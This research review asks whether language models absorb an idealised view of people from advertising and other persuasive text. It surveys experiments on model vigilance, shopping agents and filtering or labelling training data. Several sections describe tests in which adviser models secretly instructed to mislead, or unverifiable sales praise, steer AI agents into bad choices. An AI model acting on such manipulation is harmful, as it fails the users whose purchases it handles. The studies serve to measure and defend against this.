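According to research cited in the paper, post-training can leave a base model's internal structure in place while reducing its influence on the model's answers. If post-training had kept a suspicious view of people out of Gemma's answers in this way, the internal readings for self-interest and harm should have been clearly higher than the ratings, but they weren't. The extra virtue appeared mostly in the ratings, as one might expect if training had rewarded charitable answers. But post-training can also change internal representations, so the weak signal for malice could come from either pretraining or post-training.

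Politeness is a poor explanation for the excessive rationality. When models reasoned step by step in Liu and colleagues' study, the correlation between their predictions and expected value rose from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.94 for GPT-4o. A model that can calculate the right answer may have trouble predicting that people will miss it, just as experts often fail to foresee beginners' mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, that editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books, news and blogs before models are trained on them. That would distort the text, but the editing isn't necessarily meant to sell anything. Bini and colleagues even conjecture that human feedback makes models' preferences more human, although they didn't test this.

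### Tracing the error to text

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) came closer to tracing the source of an error in which models idealise people. The researchers had eight models invent social roles for people in a simulated chat room, then compared the occupations with estimates of the world's workforce and with how often occupations appear in Google's collection of digitised books.

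| Occupations | World's workforce | Mentions in books | Roles invented by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6–62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | up to 13.5% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7–6.4% |

The odds that a person is a professional are about nine times as high in the books as in the workforce, and between three and 14 times as high among the models' characters. This resemblance makes it plausible that the models learned the slant from their training text. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because books are only part of that text and a request for chat participants may itself make teachers and engineers likelier answers than farmhands. The slant in the books also looks more like reporting bias than persuasion, since authors write about doctors to describe events that interest readers.

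The models' conversations were also more positive and repetitive than human ones. Bian and colleagues examined datasets of human feedback and found that they favour positive and repetitive responses. The study therefore suggests that the prestigious jobs come from pretraining text and the cheerful talk from post-training, so different idealised errors may well have different causes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of persuasive text, but the direction of the errors provides some evidence about it. The European magazine advertisements that Czarnecka and colleagues coded appealed to status far more often than to kindness. A model that learned about people from such advertisements should predict that people are vain and fond of expensive things. The twins and the whistleblower ratings err towards trust, duty and concern for others. Those errors look more like the way people and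 organisations describe themselves, or like the effect of post-training, than like advertising. The preference for premium jam fits advertising better, but that finding has the weakest human comparison.

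## Experiments on whether models discount interested sources

A model that accounted for authors' motives could learn from advertisements without adopting their slant. Researchers have tested whether language models do this when they read recommendations, sponsorships and sales listings. The results are only partial evidence about the third link, that learners adopt the distortion, because the experiments tested how models treat text in a prompt rather than text they were trained on.

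### Advice, referral bonuses and sponsored videos

In a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues ran three experiments. The first tested whether models distinguish what someone tells them from what they observe, roughly the difference between an advertisement and a diary. Two players, both played by the same model, estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The first player had easy images, and the second had hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player saw either a number the first player offered as advice or, by spying, the first player's actual answer, and could then revise its guess.

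GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both shifted their answers significantly less towards advice than towards spied answers. They also shifted further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for one. People in the original version of the game moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers, so they also discounted advice only slightly. The models were easier to influence when they reasoned step by step, moving more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

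The second experiment reused the recommendations from Oktar and colleagues' study of people, which varied the speaker's payment and closeness to the listener. Ten language models judged the recommended option, the speaker's trustworthiness and the appeal of the payment. Wu and colleagues entered each language model's trust and payment ratings into the rational model of vigilance, then compared the predictions with that language model's judgements of the option.

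| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Three small models | 0.29–0.61 | 0.27–0.70 |

DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model varied widely around its average. It was 0.79 when someone recommended the product to DeepSeek-R1 itself, but −0.14 when DeepSeek-R1 was helping a user who had received the recommendation.

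A high correlation shows that a model's scores are consistent, but the model could still discount interested sources too little. Suppose one model scores a credit card at 80 out of 100 when an unpaid friend recommends it and 20 when a well-paid stranger does, while another gives it 95 and 80. If their other scores are spaced in the same proportions, both models could correlate perfectly with the rational model, although the second barely discounts the stranger's recommendation. The format probably also helped the models, because each one judged all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which made the payments hard to overlook.

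For the third experiment, the team took 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube videos and used GPT-4o to remove the brand and product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B read the transcripts and rated the product's quality, the benefit of the deal to the channel, and the channel's trustworthiness, each in a separate conversation. The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

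Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the increase was significant in eight. The highest correlation was 0.31, for a GPT-4o prompt that had scored about zero without the sentence. Even with the added sentence, the fit was better for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest in ten combinations, and was effectively zero for both in the other two. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in longer transcripts distracts models from the speaker's motives.

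The fall in correlation from about 0.9 to below 0.2 probably overstates how much vigilance the models lost. Every channel had been paid, so motives varied less than in the invented scenarios, which alone would lower the correlation. A sensible reader would also judge a product partly by what the transcript reveals about it, which the rational model leaves out. But the extra sentence gave the models no new facts, so the improvement suggests they had been neglecting motives they could have considered. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the sponsorship test included no reasoning models.

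### Newer models and misleading advice

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models as agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the task closest to advertising, the agent had to pick the best deal from online listings for the same item, such as a car or a phone, while avoiding a real scam. Another model, GPT-5, had the correct answer and sent the agent a suggestion, under hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. The other two tasks were finding a safe download and choosing a software fix.

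Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67% to 74%. Misleading advice lowered success by 41 percentage points on average, and by 46 points in the shopping task. Yet the models could often recognise bad advice when asked about it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated actions recommended by misleading advisers at −0.47 on average and those recommended by helpful advisers at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but were naively trusting. The shopping task used only ten items, so the results for any single model are rough.

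One remedy was to tell the agent that advice could be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow only advice it believed to be correct. Success rose by 18 points under misleading advice but fell by 16 under helpful advice, so the prompt seems mostly to have made agents follow advice less, whether it was helpful or misleading.

The team's other remedy, a "vigilance harness", splits the decision into separate queries. One identifies the action the adviser wants, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's wording, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The harness starts with a trust level λ of 0.5. After the first rating v, the team's settings change this to

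λ = 0.5 + 0.25v² if v is positive, or 0.5 − 0.25v² if it is negative.

If the advised action differs from the agent's own choice, the agent follows the adviser only when λ exceeds the agent's estimate of its own success rate. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would need to rate the advised action above 0.89 to follow it at the first decision. A rating of 0.54, the average for helpful advice, raises λ only to 0.57. The harness improved success under misleading advice by 36 points and lowered it under helpful advice by 17. In a task with only one decision, much of this protection must come from the agent keeping its own choice unless the advice looks nearly perfect.

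A value learner that distrusted everyone would discard honest accounts along with advertisements. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore measured how well seven models tell good challenges from bad ones, separately from how readily they give in. Simulated users challenged answers that were right and answers that were wrong. If H is the share of correct challenges a model accepts and F the share of incorrect ones, its sensitivity is

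d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts 90% of correct challenges and 60% of incorrect ones has a d′ of about 1.0. So does one that accepts 40% and 10%. The second looks much more resistant to manipulation, but it is no better at recognising it.

Only the two GPT-6 models in the study discriminated well. Citing a source the model couldn't check made five of the seven models give in more readily and four discriminate less well. Telling models to change an answer only for verifiable reasons mainly changed how readily they gave in, and improved discrimination in only one model. The study tested disagreements with users over facts, so the results don't show how well the GPT-6 models would handle a seller, but they do show that not all current models discriminate poorly.

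### Who makes a claim, and how often

Models also treat sources differently when no source has an obvious motive. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. Each table was attributed to an invented source, and the study measured how much these attributions changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

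Repetition could reverse this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models' preference shifted by about 30 percentage points, enough to make them favour it over a government table. When one table instead named two social media users as its sources, the shift was only about six points. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to independent agreement. Telling them to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

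Schuster and colleagues did not test companies or advertisers as sources, but a preference for institutions could still mislead a value learner, since press releases come from organisations and the accounts that might correct them often come from individuals. Advertisers also pay to repeat their claims, though repetition in training data may not have the same effect as repetition in a prompt.

Small models may give some weight to even an obviously unreliable source. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked three models with about two to three billion parameters multiple-choice questions, adding that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. On average, a hint from a given source multiplied the model's odds for the suggested answer by roughly the same factor, whether those odds had been high or low. The professor's factor was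 the largest, and the friend's and the dog's were nearly identical.

If a source picks the right one of four answers with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of its suggestion by

3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25%, the factor is 1, so the hint should change nothing. Below 25%, the hint should make the suggested answer less likely. But the two models given this test became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer even when told the source was right 25% of the time, or never. The hint still had a small positive effect when the source was openly malicious, and warnings not to trust a quoted source reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

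Post-training may contribute to this. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, although it responded more strongly to the informative one. Robinson and colleagues similarly suggest, without testing this, that training on human feedback may teach models to trust too readily, because it rewards them for satisfying users. A model could therefore learn from its corpus that sellers exaggerate and still treat their claims as accurate.

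### Shopping agents and sales copy

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which three AI models chose products from a mock online shop that assigned labels at random. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label reduced the chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. An "Overall Pick" label, which looks like the platform's own endorsement, raised it to between 20% and 43%. The models seem to have discounted labelled advertising a little and given the platform's endorsement a lot of weight, although a platform may have its own reasons to promote a product.

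Unlabeled sales text was more effective. When another AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopper, without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopper. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but a few added more than 20 points.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, isolated the effect of praise that gives no checkable information, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool". GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two software tools for a task. Combining four kinds of praise raised the praised tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A verifiable specification had about the same effect as a single superlative.

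Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the job, the same praise made nano choose it more often, up from 16% to 51% of the time, and mini up from 0% to 21%. The models could evidently ignore praise when a tool was plainly unsuitable, but they were easier to sway when they had to compare numbers, and what people want is rarely as clear-cut as whether a tool covers a region or language.

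The size of an effect also depends on the measure. If a model chooses every praised product when prices are equal, its choices can't show which praise is strongest. To get around this, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) raised the praised product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the percentage price increase that each sentence offset for a pair of headphones.

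| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A best-seller that over 10,000 customers chose | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the rival's listing has 1 in 10 returning it) | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0% | 0% |

Paying more for a best-seller may be reasonable if the claim is true. The result in the third row is harder to defend, because both listings give the same return rate. GPT-4o did distinguish relevant endorsements from irrelevant ones. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. This shows vigilance about competence, but none of the sentences gave a reason to question the endorser's motives.

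These prices also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, largely because it gave price little weight. GPT-4o is old, and models differ enough that its results may be a poor guide to its successors.

Making the seller's interest obvious helps some models more than others. In an exploratory part of Wang's study, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of five models chose the sales-heavy listing, by 26 to 34 percentage points. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the rate only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. Unlike the label, the warning left models to work out which listing it applied to.

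Separating the facts from the sales pitch often worked better than warning about the pitch. When Wang put the tools' limits in structured fields and removed the sales text, nano chose a tool with an adequate limit 88% of the time, up from 49%. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source models whose instructions hinted at a sponsor. They recommended the sponsor's more expensive flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The vigilance harness also rates an action without showing the model the adviser's arguments. All three methods rely on facts that exist apart from the pitch, such as a price or a file-size limit. A learner trying to infer from an advertisement what buyers want has no such facts to consult.

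### How well people discount advertising

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed an account of vigilance in which people learn throughout their lives how others try to influence them. People use this knowledge, along with what they know about the topic and the persuader, to decide how to respond. A shopper may take a sales assistant's compliment as friendliness, then see it as a sales tactic after realising that compliments help sell jackets. The shopper may still decide to buy the jacket because it fits.

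People don't always use what they know about persuasion. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), compared people in the role of customer with people who only observed the sale. When the salesperson's ulterior motive was not obvious, customers occupied with the conversation thought the salesperson was more sincere than observers did. When it was obvious, both groups took it into account. The models in Wu and colleagues' sponsorship test showed a similar pattern. They did better when the prompt drew attention to motives and worse when they had more to read.

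Disclosure helps people as well. Wang cites research in which clearer labels on search advertisements reduced clicks. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used warnings that an AI may have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. One version also told people which way the AI was trying to persuade them.

People discount interested sources imperfectly, even when they know the source is selling something. The South African borrowers knew that the lender wanted their business, but a photograph on the letter still affected how many applied. Matching human vigilance would therefore be a modest achievement for a model. It is unclear which current models do so in shopping, because neither Allouah and colleagues nor Buecheler and colleagues gave people the same choices they gave the models. Buecheler and colleagues contrast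 GPT-4o's weak response to scarcity with the strong human response in earlier research, but they tested only one sentence about scarcity.

### Believing a pitch and learning from one

All these experiments test whether a model believes or follows a message it has just read. A model might reject an advertisement's claim that a car is reliable and still have learned, from thousands of similar advertisements, that drivers long for mountain roads. Conversely, an easily misled shopping agent might have an accurate picture of shoppers, because learning to predict advertisements in pretraining doesn't require believing them. The model could learn that car advertisements show mountains and, separately, that most drivers talk to their friends about petrol.

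None of these tests required a model to infer what an advertisement's audience wanted, either. A seller's choice of theme may reveal this even when the seller's praise is worthless as evidence.

An experiment on training could test this directly. Researchers would invent a product, so that the model couldn't already know who buys it, and decide that 30% of its buyers care most about adventure and 70% about running costs. They would then continue training three copies of the same base model on different documents:

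| Copy | Training documents | Share about adventure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Private accounts by buyers | 30% |
| B | The same accounts, plus four times as much advertising | 66% |
| C | The same accounts, plus four times as many others with the advertisements' mix of themes | 66% |

Afterwards, with no advertisement in the prompt, each copy would estimate what share of buyers care most about adventure and predict what individual buyers will choose. If B answered like A, at about 30%, it would have discounted the advertisements during training. If B answered like C, at about 66%, it would have treated them like buyers' own accounts. An answer in between would measure how much of the distortion B absorbed. C is needed because adding a large amount of text about adventure might change a model's answers, whoever wrote it.

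The researchers would have to repeat the training with different products and themes, and test the copies again after post-training. Tice and colleagues' work on documents about AI behaviour shows that such experiments are feasible with models of several billion parameters. Giving the same copies a standard test of vigilance would also show whether the models that best discount a pitch in a prompt learn least from pitches in training.

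## Trials of filtering, labelling and adding behavioural data

The fourth link in the argument is that corrections reduce the distortion. Researchers have tried removing kinds of text from a corpus, labelling text by source and adding records of what people do, but usually for other purposes, such as raising scores on general benchmarks. None of their pretraining trials measured whether a model's estimate of what people want became more accurate, so they are only indirect evidence for this link. Trials that train models on recorded choices give more direct evidence, because they at least compare predictions with behaviour.

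### Training on one register at a time

Common quality filters remove most sales copy as a side effect, but they change so much else that it is hard to tell from their results how sales copy itself affects a model. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) took English web pages that a classifier had already sorted by register, or type of text, and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each register for 100 billion tokens. They averaged each model's accuracy over nine tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

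| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |
| Machine translations | 37.4% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Opinion, including reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Unfiltered mix of all registers | 45.7% |
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion combined | 47.5% |

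Training on sales text produced one of the weaker models, and training on opinion text produced a surprisingly good one. This gives developers a reason to cut sales text that has nothing to do with values. But Myntti and colleagues never removed only the sales text from the full mix, so the table doesn't show how much it harms a model trained on that mix. The model trained on the unfiltered mix, which contained plenty of sales text, still beat almost every model trained on a single type of text.

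The tests also didn't measure whether a model is right about what people want, which is what matters for a value learner. The closest test has questions about social situations, and models trained on opinion text did well on it. But a model could know how people behave at a funeral and still wrongly believe that most drivers want to drive on mountain roads.

Choosing registers by such scores could even discard useful evidence. When the team added discussion forums to a mix of instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative, average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.4%. The forums may have done no harm themselves, since adding them left less room for the other registers. A developer who followed the scores would still drop the forums, where customers complain to one another, and keep opinion text, which includes sermons and columns written to change what readers believe. Each model took about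 10,750 GPU hours to train, so few developers will repeat the experiment just to learn about advertising.

### Putting the source in front of the text

Labelling keeps the text and adds information about where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name in front of each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the name. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The method takes almost no extra work because crawlers already record web addresses.

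With labels, a model can learn that mountains come up often on car makers' sites and petrol on drivers' forums, instead of averaging the two sources. In the invented car market, it could learn that adventure makes up 75% of the car makers' text and 30% of the drivers'. It would still need a reason to think that the 30% describes buyers. Labels may also make little difference when a question has no label. In the last phase of MeCo's training, the model sees advertisements and private accounts mixed together again without labels, so it might still give the pooled answer of 66%.

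The gain doesn't seem to depend on understanding sources. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses worked too, and concluded that the labels mainly group documents from the same source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a website's name alone helps less than the full address, whose later part usually reflects the topic. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from information about the topic. A sponsored article on a newspaper's site also has the newspaper's name in its address, so the label would give the advertiser the newspaper's credibility.

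Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on 1.5-billion-parameter models. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Labels for topic and format, which would identify a product page as such, did not speed up training. The team mixed in 10% of unlabelled documents throughout training. When it tried MeCo's schedule instead, it couldn't reproduce the benefit that Gao and colleagues had reported, and it suggests that different data, models and test software may explain this.

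Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, whose filter had already removed most product pages, so the format labels had little sales text to separate. The need for worked examples is also a concern. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial grammars, found that training with labels can make a model worse when prompts are short, because the model becomes less able to infer the kind of text from a few words. This could affect a question as short as "What do car buyers want?"

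Format labels were more useful for steering a finished model. Fan and colleagues put a label in the prompt and then exaggerated its effect:

P_guided(x) ∝ P(x | no label) × [P(x | label) / P(x | no label)]^γ

Here x is the next piece of text. At γ = 1 the model writes as it would under the label, and a larger γ pushes it further in that direction. With a label for health articles and γ = 1.5, a judge model gave the labelled model's continuations of health prompts 9.07 out of 10, compared with 7.66 for an ordinary model given the same treatment.

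Guidance that improves a model's prose can still make its estimates of preferences less accurate. Suppose a model puts adventure at 66% without a label and at 30% under the label "private account". Applying the formula to the two themes gives adventure 30% at γ = 1, which is correct, but 17% at γ = 1.5. Fan and colleagues warn that guided outputs no longer form a faithful probability distribution. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2, their model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". A developer who wants to estimate preferences from a labelled model should leave γ at 1.

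### Learning which sources to trust

Labels would be more valuable if models learned which ones to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach them this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did (queen). Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

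The team then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to check them against. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had included the reliable string. It had learned more from the source that had been right before, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. This is something like vigilance during training, which the experiments with prompts couldn't test.

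The data were artificial, and the effect was small. It grew with model size and shrank when the strings became less reliable guides. The researchers couldn't explain why the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did better on definitions with a brand-new string than on those with the reliable one.

Advertising would be a harder case. The model distinguished the unreliable source because its definitions contradicted answers elsewhere. If an agency published only its true stories about adventure, they wouldn't contradict other sources, and a model that scored sources by accuracy might give the agency more weight. To detect the slant, the model would have to compare how often each theme appears in different sources, and the experiment provides no evidence that it would.

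### Fine-tuning on recorded choices

Records of how people behave could supply what persuasive and aspirational media leave out. The usual method is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than ten million choices. They wrote out every session in plain English and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses. Training the resulting model, Centaur, took about five days on a single GPU.

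The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. The model gave these participants' choices an average probability of about 56% before fine-tuning and about 64% afterwards, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Centaur also beat the specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available. It did better than Llama on some experiments unlike any in its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

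This looks like a promising remedy for models that assume people are more rational than they are. But predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than predicting their choices without that record. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur both ways and found that it often predicted choices well but behaved unlike people when it ran on its own. In a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, it stuck to the old rule much more than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported better results from running Centaur alone, such as average winnings of 54.1 points in a gambling game where people averaged 52.8, but similar winnings can come from different choices.

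Other critics suspected that Centaur ignores the experiments and only continues patterns in each person's choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by hiding parts of the prompt from 14 smaller models fine-tuned on the same data. When they masked what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned, so the models do use the content of the experiments.

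The same study's results were less encouraging for new situations. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter original. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models predicted people better than the best model with no fine-tuning, although that model was at least as large as any of them. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before. Oh and Gobet conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little, and that the range of experiments limits the models. Training took only 3 to 49 hours on one GPU.

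Psychological experiments also give a skewed picture of behaviour. Binz and colleagues say that their data concentrate on learning and decision-making, come mostly from rich Western countries and leave out experiments that can't be expressed in text. Psychologists also tend to study situations where people do something interesting, often a mistake, so a model trained on the results might expect shoppers to make more mistakes than they do. Few of the participants were spending their own money on something they would have to live with.

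### Shopping logs and diaries

Purchase logs are closer to what a value learner needs. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 customers. Only 14% of the sessions ended in a purchase. Models had to predict each customer's next action exactly, down to the words of a search. The best model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.25% to 17.26%.

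Accuracy was still low after fine-tuning, but the change in the kind of error matters more here. Models that had not been fine-tuned bought too often and seldom revised a search. For example, after a customer searched for "disney gift", Claude clicked on a gift card in the results, whereas the customer and the fine-tuned model both searched again for "disney gift card". Fine-tuning also brought the mix of actions closer to that of real customers, who usually leave without buying anything.

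Training on a log reduced one error that favours sellers, but the error may not have come from advertisements. Lu and colleagues suspect that it arose because developers train and test shopping agents on completing purchases, an industry habit that has little to do with text on the web. The training method also matters. *Customer-R1* (2025) found that a model trained only by reinforcement learning mostly predicted purchases, reviews and searches, and that adding supervised training on real sessions restored a more balanced mix.

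The customers in Lu and colleagues' study had agreed to test a new feature and share their data, so they may not be typical. The models read a simplified text version of each page, without the photographs the customers saw. The log contained no reasons for the customers' actions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one for each action, and these reasons improved the results. If a language model explains people's behaviour too charitably, such reasons could reintroduce the idealised picture that the behavioural data was meant to correct.

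An online shop is also designed to sell, so its log shows what people do while someone is trying to persuade them. The log doesn't record regret, or anything the shop doesn't stock. A time-use diary, in which people list what they did over a day, covers activities outside the shop too. *XChoice* (2026) compared 4,307 people's diaries from the American Time Use Survey with how language models divided up a day. It didn't train models on the diaries. On average, people spent 247 minutes on work, 266 on leisure, 578 on sleep and personal care, and 349 on everything else.

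Researchers have trained simpler statistical models on diaries, mostly to predict when households use electricity. *Hierarchical Semi-Markov Models with Duration-Aware Dynamics for Activity Sequences* (2025) points out that such work often treats diaries as a simple random sample, although they need survey weights to represent the population. If a survey collected half its diaries at weekends, an unweighted average would treat the weekend as three and a half days long. Diaries are also self-reports, subject to social desirability bias, and time spent is only a rough guide to what people want, since few people who work four hours a day do so because they prefer it to leisure.

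### Adding documents or removing them

The best evidence that changing a pretraining corpus can change a model's dispositions is still Tice and colleagues' work on text about AI, which also allows a rough comparison of removing data and adding it. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replacing those documents with others lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up only about 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 9%.

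The team had written those documents around the test questions, which gave the additions an advantage. But on other questions, for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 22% with the filter and to 6% with the additions. The additions still worked when they appeared only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, models given them that late made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout.

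Average scores on general benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so the team could do only one per condition. The tests were limited to simple choices between two actions.

By analogy, adding a fairly small amount of candid text late in training might help a value learner more than removing a lot of advertising. But Tice and colleagues wanted their model to behave like the AI systems in the new documents, whether or not real systems behave that well, while a value learner needs documents that describe people accurately. Training on a million invented stories about thrifty, generous shoppers would probably move a model towards another idealised picture.

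The experiment with three copies of one model, an invented product and known buyers could settle much of this. Researchers would train more copies on the same documents, either filtered, labelled or supplemented with extra private accounts, and compare each copy's answer with the true 30%. If adding documents late in training works as well for preferences as it did for behaviour, they could run these tests without pretraining a model from scratch.

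### Repairing the car market

Some of what such an experiment might find can be calculated in advance. The corpus was 80% advertisements, which showed adventure 75% of the time, and 20% private accounts, which showed it 30% of the time, the same rate as the buyers. The table shows the effect of several repairs, assuming a learner that simply counts themes.

| Repair | Estimated share of adventure-minded buyers |
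|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Drop 90% of advertisements | 43% |
| Drop 90% of advertisements and, by mistake, half the private accounts | 50% |
| Divide the odds in advertisements by 4 (the true multiplier is 7) | 43% |
| Use 100 private accounts and nothing else | 30%, plus or minus 9 points |
| The same, if reporting bias doubles the odds in private accounts | 46%, plus or minus 10 points |

A filter that catches 90% of advertisements sounds thorough. But it leaves 8 advertisements for every 20 private accounts, and

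(8 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.30) / 28 = 0.43

The filter loses much of its benefit if it also removes private accounts, as FineWeb-Edu's filter did with nearly all user reviews. Dividing the odds in advertisements by 4 instead of 7 gives odds of 3/4, or a probability of 43%, which leaves the same error as the filter.

A hundred private accounts are a tiny sample, but their error is random, so using 300 would reduce the margin of error from 9 points to about 5. Estimates from the filtered corpus and the badly corrected advertisements would still be 13 points too high with a billion documents. An estimate from about 50 private accounts would be closer to the truth than either of them 19 times out of 20, so anchor data matters more than volume.

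The anchor also has to be sound. With reporting bias, the estimate in the last row of the table is further off than 43%, so a developer might do better to survey a random sample of buyers confidentially.

The advertisements are still useful. From a hundred sound accounts, the learner can estimate that between 21% and 39% of buyers are adventure-minded, which means the multiplier is between about 5 and 11. In the earlier example of a second country, sellers distort to the same degree and show adventure half the time. The learner could then estimate that 8% to 18% of buyers there care most about adventure, without any private accounts from that country.

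Anchor data can correct a model's predictions in a similar way. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) lists several methods that combine a few human answers with many simulated ones, including prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) for the people asked

Suppose a model predicts that 66% of 10,000 buyers are adventure-minded. The developer asks a random 100 of them and finds that the true figure for this group is 31%, while the model had predicted 68%. The corrected estimate for all buyers is 66 + (31 − 68), or 29%. A badly biased model can still help, as long as its predictions reflect real differences between buyers. The method corrects the average without retraining the model, so the model's predictions about individual buyers don't change.

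### Checking a corrected model

To find out whether a correction has worked, a developer needs behavioural data not used in training, from each area where people will use the system. The developer should hold back whole products or situations as well as some of the people, because Oh and Gobet's results on unfamiliar experiments show that holding back people alone isn't enough. For example, if the system will advise on cars, pensions and holidays, the developer might train it on records about cars and pensions, then check its predictions about holidays.

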